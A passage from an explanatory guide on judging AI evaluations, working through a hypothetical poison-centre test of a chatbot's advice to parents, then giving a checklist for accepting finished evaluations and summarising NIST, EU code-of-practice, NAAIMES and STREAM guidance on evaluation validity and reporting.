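The engineer then runs 60 downloadable models on the centre's own computers and ranks the items. The toxicologists reread the 20 most suspect items and find three faulty ones, correcting two and dropping one. Only five faults were left to find, so the rate of three in 20 is well below the 84% that Truong and colleagues report, but 20 random items would have contained fewer than one fault on average.

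Both remaining faults end up among the final 150 items, so a perfect chatbot that never matched a wrong key would score 98.7%. The centre can't know this, so it asks a third toxicologist to answer a random 50 of the items, and she finds no wrong key. That result is compatible with up to seven wrong keys in the whole set, so the centre can say only that such a chatbot would probably score between 95% and 100%.

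To check the grading, two toxicologists read 100 of the chatbot's replies and separately decide which action each reply recommends. They agree on 94, for a kappa of about 0.9. The LLM grader matches their final verdict on 93 of the 100.

The chatbot recommends the keyed action for 129 of the 150 items. In six of its 21 errors, it tells the parent to stay at home when the key calls for an ambulance or a hospital. The centre can report the result like this:

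> In November 2026, with web search off and one attempt per message, the chatbot recommended the correct action for 129 of 150 newly written messages about household poisonings (86%, 95% interval 79% to 91%). In six cases it advised staying at home when the child needed urgent care.

The six dangerous errors are compatible with a rate of about 1.5% to 8.5% on similar messages. The result doesn't support calling the chatbot safe for parents to use, because one toxicologist invented all the messages, and a frightened parent may leave out the product's name or misread the reply.

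### A checklist for accepting a finished evaluation

A reader who receives a finished evaluation can put the following questions to whoever produced it.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| What may I conclude from the score? | One sentence that names the system, the users and the task |
| Who wrote the items, the keys and the scoring program? | The relevant qualifications and experience of each person, with a list of the steps they worked on |
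| Did a second specialist answer the items without seeing the keys? | The agreement rate, and the number of keys that changed as a result |
| What do an empty reply and a copy of the key score? | 0% and 100%, or an explanation |
| How do you know the grading is right? | Agreement with specialists on fresh replies, separately for safe and harmful ones |
| Did anyone check items that the model passed? | The size of a random sample and the number of errors in it |
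| Which model did you test, and how? | Version, host, date, tools, instructions, settings and number of attempts |
| Who could have seen the items before the test? | A list that includes chatbots and outside companies |
| How many items are there, and where did they come from? | The number, the method of selection and an interval around the score |
| What did you change after seeing any results? | A version history that gives a reason for each deleted item |

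Some gaps in a report are easy to fill later. If the report omits a confidence interval, the reader can calculate one from the number of items, and an engineer can test in a few minutes how an empty reply scores. If no second specialist has answered the items, the commissioner should pay for one to do so before relying on the score. If nobody can say how the items were selected, the score applies only to those items.

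### What current guidance asks of evaluators

Much of the official guidance is voluntary, and some is still in draft. NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST's AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions. In the toxicologist's case, 86% is the accuracy on the 150 items, and the interval from 79% to 91% is an estimate of the accuracy on similar messages.

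NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to what a hospital needs. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. In late November 2026, NIST also requested comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift means how much a system improves people's ability to do a task, which the laboratory trial with novices tried to measure.

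NAAIMES asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, to compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample, and to report uncertainty. Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators agree on the experiments and draft the report of results before they gain access to the model. But the guidance doesn't cover interpreting results or testing whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level, which NAAIMES says requires expertise in the subject. A hospital therefore needs other guidance on both tasks, which are among the hardest it faces.

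The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets more formal requirements for developers who sign it. As NAAIMES notes, an appendix on safety and security requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the toxicologist's case, internal validity would mean that the score reflects the chatbot's advice and not a fault such as the grader's mishandling of empty replies, and external validity that the result holds for real parents. The code also calls for evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with subject knowledge, so neither a toxicologist nor an engineer would be enough alone.

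STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, sets out the details developers should publish about how they built, ran and graded chemical and biological tests, so that outsiders can judge the results. Neither document covers hospitals, but a hospital can write the same requirements into its contract with whoever builds the test.
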